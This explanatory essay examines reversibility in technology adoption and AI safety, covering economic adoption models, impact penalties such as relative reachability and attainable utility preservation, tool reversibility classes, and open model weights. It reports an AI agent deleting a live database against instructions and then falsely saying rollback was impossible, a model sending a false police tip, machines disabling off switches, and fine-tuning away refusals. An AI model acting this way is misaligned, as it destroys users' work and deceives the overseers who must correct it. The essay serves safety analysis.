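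Their illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch away from it. The estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

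If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the best policy takes almost 60 years. This is surprisingly long, but in this model a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. And when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time, a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

These adoption dates depend heavily on reversibility. With the slower growth rate and a one-in-two chance of getting stuck, the model's formula implies that a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times its output would adopt the technology after about 35 years. If the chance of getting stuck were one in ten, the sector would adopt after about 16 years.

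In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on using the technology could correct this. The right tax is proportional to the chance that a sector gets stuck, so a sector that halved that chance would pay half as much. If a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

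Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the danger simply by letting time pass. He assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using AI, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. His model has two periods, and a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each. The table shows the best first-period choice if full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 4, and the planner weights the second period at 90% of the first.

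| Chance that AI is harmful | Best adoption if reversible | Best adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. If adoption is reversible, the planner will know by the second period whether AI is harmful and can drop it if it is. That makes the second period worth 0.63, which more than offsets the loss. If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't drop AI that proves harmful and does better not to adopt it. Without any learning, the planner would adopt fully whenever the chance of harm was below 25%, and not at all above that. So irreversibility slows an optimistic planner down, while a slightly pessimistic one still adopts some AI to learn.

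The same assumption changes the first calculation in this section. If an agent that waits has only a 50% chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 2.5 instead of 5, and adopting now is better for any c below 13.

Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the harm. Developers can test in advance whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice. Testing how pupils will study once they all have a model is harder, and Gans uses education as an example of a setting where laboratory results may mislead. His argument for learning by use is much weaker for harms so large that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

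In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand a technology or hold it steady but never shrink it, and the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or wants. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The company can always expand more slowly than the cap allows, and when it does so out of worry, society benefits too.

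These models make very simple assumptions about reversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman give every sector in their main results the same chance of getting stuck, and Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or irreversible. In practice, a school district that still employs teachers who have taught without AI could switch back more easily than one that has let them go. Studies of deskilling suggest that adoption could itself reduce the ability to switch back, so the chance of getting stuck would rise over time. Neither model includes this effect, which would be a reason to adopt AI more slowly or to pay to maintain the old skills.

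### When waiting is the irreversible choice

One objection is that delay can also do permanent damage. Someone who dies while regulators study a medicine doesn't benefit from its approval. If waiting causes a further permanent loss of w, adopting now is better whenever c is below 8 + 2w. If w is 3, even the agent facing a withdrawal cost of 12 should adopt now.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. Some think it would. Others think the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die whatever anyone does. The chemical would harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5:

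| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst result is −12 and the treatment's is −17. Minimax regret instead uses how far each result falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. That shortfall is at most 7 for doing nothing and 5 for treating the lake, so the treatment is better under this rule. Hansson regards doing nothing as the cautious choice, but the people who depend on the lake may learn afterwards that the treatment would have worked and that they lost the lake through caution.

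Precautions can also be irreversible because the money spent on them can't be recovered. A coal power station that installs carbon-capture equipment can't easily resell it if climate change turns out milder than expected. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, note that this is a reason to act later, while the permanence of pollution is a reason to act sooner. Earlier studies had mostly concluded that taking both into account favours waiting before cutting pollution. In Pommeret and Prieur's model, that is true if cuts are cheap, but not if they are expensive enough. With the parameter values Pommeret and Prieur considered realistic, people who ignored both kinds of irreversibility would pollute too much.

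A rule of caution may also have to push people to act. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, study a series of officials who control a polluting activity without knowing where its tipping point lies. Each official arrives with a fixed opinion and ignores what earlier experience has shown. If officials too readily believe that the tipping point has already passed, they see little reason for restraint, and under broad conditions a constitution should cap the activity early on. If they are too confident that it still lies ahead, a minimum level of activity can be better than a cap. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that such rules would be less necessary if institutions preserved knowledge from one official to the next.

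The best reply to the objection is to treat waiting as a change too, and ask who could recover from it. A patient with a mild illness can wait five years for a drug trial to finish, but one with a year to live cannot, and the option to withdraw the drug later is of little use to her. Many regulators therefore allow dying patients to take drugs they have not yet approved for anyone else. Delay is still often less risky than adoption, because a society that puts off a useful technology for a year can often adopt it the next year and lose only the gains in between, whereas it may be unable to remove a harmful one at all. But the society has to check that this is true in the case at hand, and that someone is using the year to learn. The people around Hansson's lake could try the iron acetate in one enclosed bay, if the lake would survive long enough for them to see the result.

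## Reversibility tests for AI systems and their developers

AI agents now edit files, book flights and send messages with little supervision, so the agent that makes a change often also judges whether it can be undone. If the agent judges by its own abilities, it may overestimate how easily others could undo the change, even if it is right about itself. Suppose an agent could rebuild a hospital's scheduling system overnight, while the hospital's staff would need six months. The agent might delete the system as an experiment because it considers the deletion reversible. If the agent then broke down, or the hospital stopped paying for it, the staff would have to spend six months rebuilding the system.

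This problem gets worse as a machine becomes more capable. If everything else stays fixed, new abilities can't lower its best chance of recovery. They can therefore add to the changes it counts as reversible but can't remove any, even though the people around it are no better at undoing those changes than before.

### Relative reachability and the box in the corner

The problem appears in early research on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A robot rewarded for crossing a room may break a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for every option the robot destroys.

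They first define how reachable one state is from another. R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is 1 or slightly less. If γ is 1, this is simply the robot's best chance of ever getting from x to y. It has the same form as R(A), the best chance of recovery, with no deadline and no budget. The penalty for being in state s is then

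d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x in the set S, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability.

In one of their tests, a robot on a small grid has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one leaves it where the robot can still move it. With relative reachability, the robot took the longer route. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, did not help. Both routes get the maximum penalty because the robot ends up on the other side of the box and can't get back to exactly where it began.

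A smaller example shows whose powers the formula measures. Put a box in the middle of a room of three by three squares, and ignore where the robot stands. A robot that can only push can get the box from the middle to any of the nine squares. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it into one of two corners, so three squares remain within reach. From a corner it can't move the box at all. A robot with a gripper can also pull, so it can always get the box to all nine squares. With γ = 1, the penalties are:

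| Robot | Box against a wall | Box in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Can only push | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Can push and pull | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's owner can also only push, the box in the corner is stuck for the owner in both rows. Fitting the gripper removed the penalty without making the owner any better off. Setting γ to 0.99 hardly helps. If each move of the box counts as one step, the robot with the gripper then gets a penalty of about 0.009 for the corner, a hundredth of the penalty for the robot without it.

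A robot that protects its own options may also interfere with what people choose to do. In another test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. Eating is irreversible, so when the baseline was the starting state, the robot took the dish off the belt. It no longer had this incentive when the baseline was what would have happened if it had done nothing. But Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that no choice of baseline satisfied her. For example, if a robot opens the front door to go shopping and the baseline then resets to an open door, the penalty discourages it from closing the door behind it.

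### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the machine a set of extra reward functions, each standing for something that somebody might want done. Before taking action a in state s, the machine estimates how well it could pursue each extra goal i afterwards, written Q_i(s, a), and how well it could if it did nothing for that step, written Q_i(s, ∅). The penalty is

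Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

summed over the extra goals. The designers scale this, multiply it by a weight λ and subtract it from the ordinary reward.

The extra goals don't have to resemble what people really want. In small gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. Turner and colleagues explain that this works because goals overlap. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

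The vertical bars mean that the machine is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage a machine from disabling its own off switch, because a machine that people can't turn off can pursue more goals. Even with the full penalty, a version that looks only one step ahead failed the off-switch test. If shutdown is two steps away, that version's penalty for disabling the switch is 1, instead of the 250 that would match the lasting gain in ability.

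Attainable utility preservation therefore discourages a machine from acquiring a gripper during a task. It does much less about a gripper the machine already has, because each Q_i still measures what the machine itself could do at its best.

Turner and colleagues could reply that this is the right thing to measure, because their aim is to keep the machine able to do what people want once people have corrected its instructions. If the owner asks for the box back, the robot with the gripper can fetch it. Like the argument that AI makes up for lost human skills, this reply holds only while the machine still works and obeys. The owner also has to know what to ask for.

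### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water at the edge into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people only want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it. If somebody had balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them would take a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath somebody's late husband took, nothing can restore it.

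The bucket, the pool and the robot's abilities are the same in all three cases, but the set of acceptable states varies. In the definition of recoverability, that set is a separate input from the policies open to the agent. A machine could therefore have an accurate list of what people can do and still misjudge reversibility because it lacks information about what they would accept.

Armstrong adds that the robot can't simply leave every bucket alone. Nearly any action does irreparable harm by the standards of some conceivable goal, so a robot that avoided all such harm would never move.

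Some commenters on the post tried to solve the problem without using human preferences. Michael Cohen pointed out that most goals don't depend on particular molecules, so attainable utility preservation should penalize spilling a mixture more if it is expensive to remake. That would separate the first two cases but not the third, since bathwater is cheap. Donald Hobson proposed ignoring differences that have no large physical consequences later, and calling an action reversible if the robot could approximately undo it within an hour. This test also depends on what the robot can do, and it would ignore a widow's grief because grief has no large physical consequences.

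Krakovna largely agreed with Armstrong, and said in the 2021 interview that a useful measure of impact probably can't be independent of values. She still thought it might need less information about what people want than a full account of their values would. That seems right for most buckets of water, since few hold water that anyone would consider irreplaceable.

### Later measures that count other people

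*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the successor to relative reachability, argues that side effects matter because people may later want other tasks done in the same place. The machine earns extra reward for remaining able to do those tasks itself. In the interview, Krakovna described this family of methods as "the agent preserving its future options". More recent work often keeps that perspective. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), for example, estimates a program's own chance of returning to an earlier state within a fixed number of steps.

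*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this omission by adding to the machine's reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do after it has finished. In the paper's test world, several agents need the same tools and a factory has only one key, so a machine that leaves the key in the wrong place can stop everyone else from working. One version of the reward counts only how well the worst-off agent would do, much like a rule of caution based on the least capable person.

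In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure human power directly. They object that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both take the machine's perspective. For each goal g that a person might have, they use a model of human behaviour, including mistakes, to estimate C(g), the discounted probability that the person would attain g. The person's power, in bits, is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where ζ > 1 favours reliable options over gambles.

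The box's owner can at first choose any of nine squares, so this gives log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if we ignore the time it takes. Once the box is stuck in a corner, the owner has one option left, which gives 0 bits. Giving the robot a gripper no longer removes the penalty for leaving the box in the corner.

However, C(g) also depends on how the machine will behave. If the robot reliably drags the box wherever the owner asks, the owner keeps nearly all of the 3.2 bits. Heitzig and Potham can include what people know about the machine, so an owner who has never heard of the gripper would score lower. But people lose any power they have only through a machine when the machine is gone, so a designer could calculate human power a second time, assuming that somebody has switched the machine off.

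Their work is theoretical so far, and they leave large-scale estimation and testing to a companion paper. The method also needs a good model of human behaviour, because a machine that overestimates people's abilities will overestimate what they can repair.

It is also difficult to decide how heavily to penalise impact. Krakovna suggested starting with a high weight, at which the machine does nothing, and lowering it until the machine becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the weight during use, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

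### Five classes for the tools AI agents use

Nobody can compute relative reachability exactly for anything much larger than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states. Today's language-model agents mostly act by calling tools, such as a command that deletes a file, and it is easier to classify those tools by whether their effects can be undone than to compute relative reachability.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that intelligence has little effect on recoverability. It divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. On this account, an action's class depends on which actions are available, so a better planner could not unsend an email without better tools.

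This resembles the system view, but an agent's means include its tools. A mail administrator may be able to remove a message from colleagues' inboxes before they read it, even though the employee who sent it cannot. An agent's means also include information. A more capable program might find that a deleted file survives in a colleague's attachments, which a weaker one with the same tools would miss. Zhai and colleagues are right about effects that no available tool can undo, but they make the class look more independent of the agent than it is.

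Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, write the agent into their definitions. They assess each action relative to a "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are in question, and sort it into one of five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
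| R2 | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, the principal can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A saved copy of a web page meets the first condition, but the second fails if the AI agent restoring the page lacks permission to edit the site, and the third fails if a journalist has read the changed page.

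If the principal is an AI agent, the second condition puts any change that needs a person to undo it into R3, so the agent has to ask. But a change that the agent can undo and its users cannot may still count as R1. A fourth condition, that some named person could also restore the earlier state, would prevent this but lead to more interruptions.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to software. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated all but two, which he left unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

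Most disagreements were over the middle of the scale, between actions that do nothing and actions that do something final. For tools labelled R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched the label. For those labelled R1, R2 or R3, only 17 of 80 did, and Sufi rated just one of the 31 tools labelled R1 as R1. These disagreements arose partly from different assumptions about who could perform the recovery, and partly from different views on whether outsiders might have seen the result.

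This is weak evidence about how often independent people would agree, because Sufi is a co-author, saw an AI system's suggestions and approved most of the ratings in batches. The original labels were also drafts written with AI help. But independent reviewers would probably face the same ambiguity unless somebody first told them who was doing the recovering.

### When restoring a file destroys work

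Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery itself. In their test, an AI agent edits a text file, and a colleague later edits a different paragraph. Someone then discovers that the agent's edit was a mistake and restores the copy saved before it. In all four versions of the test, this returned the file to exactly its earlier state and erased the colleague's work.

A three-way merge avoided the loss. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The same kind of loss occurred in databases. If an AI agent had created a table and someone had since added a row, deleting the table restored the original state but erased the row.

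Returning to the reference state is therefore the wrong goal once other people have built on the changed state. The acceptable states must include their later work, and these states become harder to reach as that work accumulates. An AI agent that checked only for a match with the saved copy would report a perfect recovery even if it had erased that work.

It is less clear that such classifications make AI agents safer. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that uses a human-written list of inverse actions to search for a sequence of steps that would undo each proposed action. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. If the list's author is 95% confident in a cancellation that loses a tenth of the value, the step scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and passes. If the cancellation loses three tenths, the step scores 0.665 and the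 gate blocks the action.

On simulated airline tasks, the gate raised the average reward of four out of six models by 0.11 to 0.18. Across all three kinds of task, it helped in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task, and it often lowered the stronger models' reward. One model's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Retail customers often want a purchase or a cancellation that is hard to undo, so a gate that blocks such actions also keeps the model from doing what the customer asked. Kang and colleagues point out that reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so their results can't show whether the gate made the models safer.

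### Noticing the damage and reporting it truthfully

To repair damage, people need to know that it exists and have a true account of what happened. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

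Lemkin could reverse the deletion throughout, but only because he doubted the report. If he had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand, or let the saved version expire. An AI agent can also wrongly report that a backup exists, and a user who trusts that report may approve a deletion that nobody can undo.

In a second case, an AI system's action went unnoticed at first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In July 2026 one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

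The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. On the day it arrived, anyone at Anthropic who knew about it could have withdrawn it with a phone call. If detectives had taken it seriously and questioned an innocent person, a call two months later would not have undone that. The time available for recovery starts running when the damage occurs, even if nobody has noticed it. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can restore a deleted database if it notices the loss within that time, but not if it notices after 60 days.

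The success rates for these requirements multiply. Suppose people notice a certain kind of damage in time in 80% of cases, get a true account of it in 90% of those, and the repair works in 95% of the cases that remain. They recover in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%, of all cases, but a developer who tested only the repair would have reported 95%.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for these safeguards in 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Of these documents, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, and 2 clearly showed a means of recovery. Only 4 clearly described a check independent of the system that had acted, and one described a way for people to challenge the result. The counts show that an outsider could rarely find out whether a system had these safeguards, but not how many systems lack them, because Shi and DiFranzo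 chose documents with a lot of technical detail and companies may have safeguards that they don't publish.

Shi and DiFranzo also warn that an AI system may write the explanation people use to judge its actions, as happened to Lemkin. The person who most needs the report may not be the user. If an AI agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket, its user can read the complete log, but the passenger may not learn of the cancellation until they reach the airport.

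A developer could use a drill to measure more directly how well people can restore a system without AI help. The developer would damage a copy of the system without telling the staff, switch off the AI agent, and time how long the staff took to notice the damage and repair it. The result would apply only to those staff and that kind of damage, but it would not depend on an AI's estimate of what people can do.

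### Whose capability laws and company rules assume

Legislators and AI companies already use reversibility as a criterion, mostly without saying who would do the recovering. Under Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can add uses of AI to the law's list of high-risk uses. In doing so it must consider, among other factors, how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed, "taking into account the technical solutions available". The article doesn't specify who they must be available to. It is most naturally read as counting any solution that exists and that somebody can obtain, which is close to the system view.

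On that reading, a wrong entry in a credit database would be easy to reverse because the firm that runs the database can change it in seconds, even though the person refused a mortgage may not know the entry exists. Two other provisions limit the effect of this reading. Under the article, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible, whatever technology is available. The Commission must also consider, separately from reversibility, whether the people affected depend on the outcome or have much less power than whoever uses the system.

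OpenAI uses a similar criterion to decide which dangerous capabilities to track most closely. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a risk qualifies only if, among other things, its harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI explains "irremediable" as meaning that no feasible measures could remedy the harm, but doesn't say for whom they must be feasible. The framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI presumably means feasible for society as a whole, including its governments and hospitals. A disaster that rich countries could repair and poor ones could not might then count as remediable. This matters less for sudden harms, which qualify even if someone could repair them later. But a slow harm, such as the gradual loss of human influence over institutions, qualifies only if it is irremediable, and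 by the time everyone agreed that it was, people might have lost the power to respond.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists how reversible a harm would be among the things Claude should weigh. For ordinary harms, it doesn't specify who would do the reversing. Claude makes the judgement, so a capable Claude might still count a harm as reversible because it could reverse the harm itself. Anthropic is clearer about mistakes in AI systems. It wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down such systems, and it is wary of giving AI any high-stakes power that people could not take back. In these cases people do the recovering, so a more capable Claude would not meet the standard any more easily.

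That is the better model for the other rules. Under Article 7, assessors would ask whether the refused borrower could get the entry corrected before the house was sold to someone else. They would need more information than they do now, and they would sometimes reach different answers for different groups, which would make it harder to classify a whole type of use at once, as the law requires.

### Weights that the developer cannot recall

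Whether a developer can reverse the release of a model depends largely on whether it has published the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model from everyone within minutes. Once it publishes them, it can stop distributing them but can't delete other people's copies.

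In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others stayed in circulation.

Even widespread cooperation would hardly help. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and each was 99.9% likely to delete it on request, the chance that all of them would delete it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000, and a single remaining copy could be used to spread the model again. Publishing a model is therefore about as close to universally irreversible as a deliberate business decision gets. The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk, but the developer can comply only partly if it has published the model rather than just hosting it.

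The safeguards on a model with published weights are easy to undo. A developer may train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who holds the weights can train it further until it complies, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Because the safeguards may not last as long as the published copies, a developer deciding whether to publish has to consider what the most capable ill-intentioned user could do, including with methods that nobody has invented yet.

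The harm from publishing a model may still be reversible. If the model helps criminals find flaws in software, programmers can fix the flaws, perhaps with the same model, and the model will matter less as better ones replace it. A large company may install the fixes within days, while a small clinic may run the old software for years. If a model helped somebody make a new pathogen, a vaccine would come too late for the first people infected.

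Publishing a model's weights can also make other changes easier to reverse. A hospital that depends on a hosted model loses it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws that version, and the hospital cannot restore it. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights, it can go back to the old version whenever an update causes trouble. A developer that can recall a model can protect people from a dangerous one, but it can also take away a model that users rely on.

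A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and publish the weights later if no serious misuse appears. This delay is useful to the extent that hosted use shows what people would do with the weights. Hosted use shows less about people who would remove the safeguards, since they can't do that until they have a copy of the weights.
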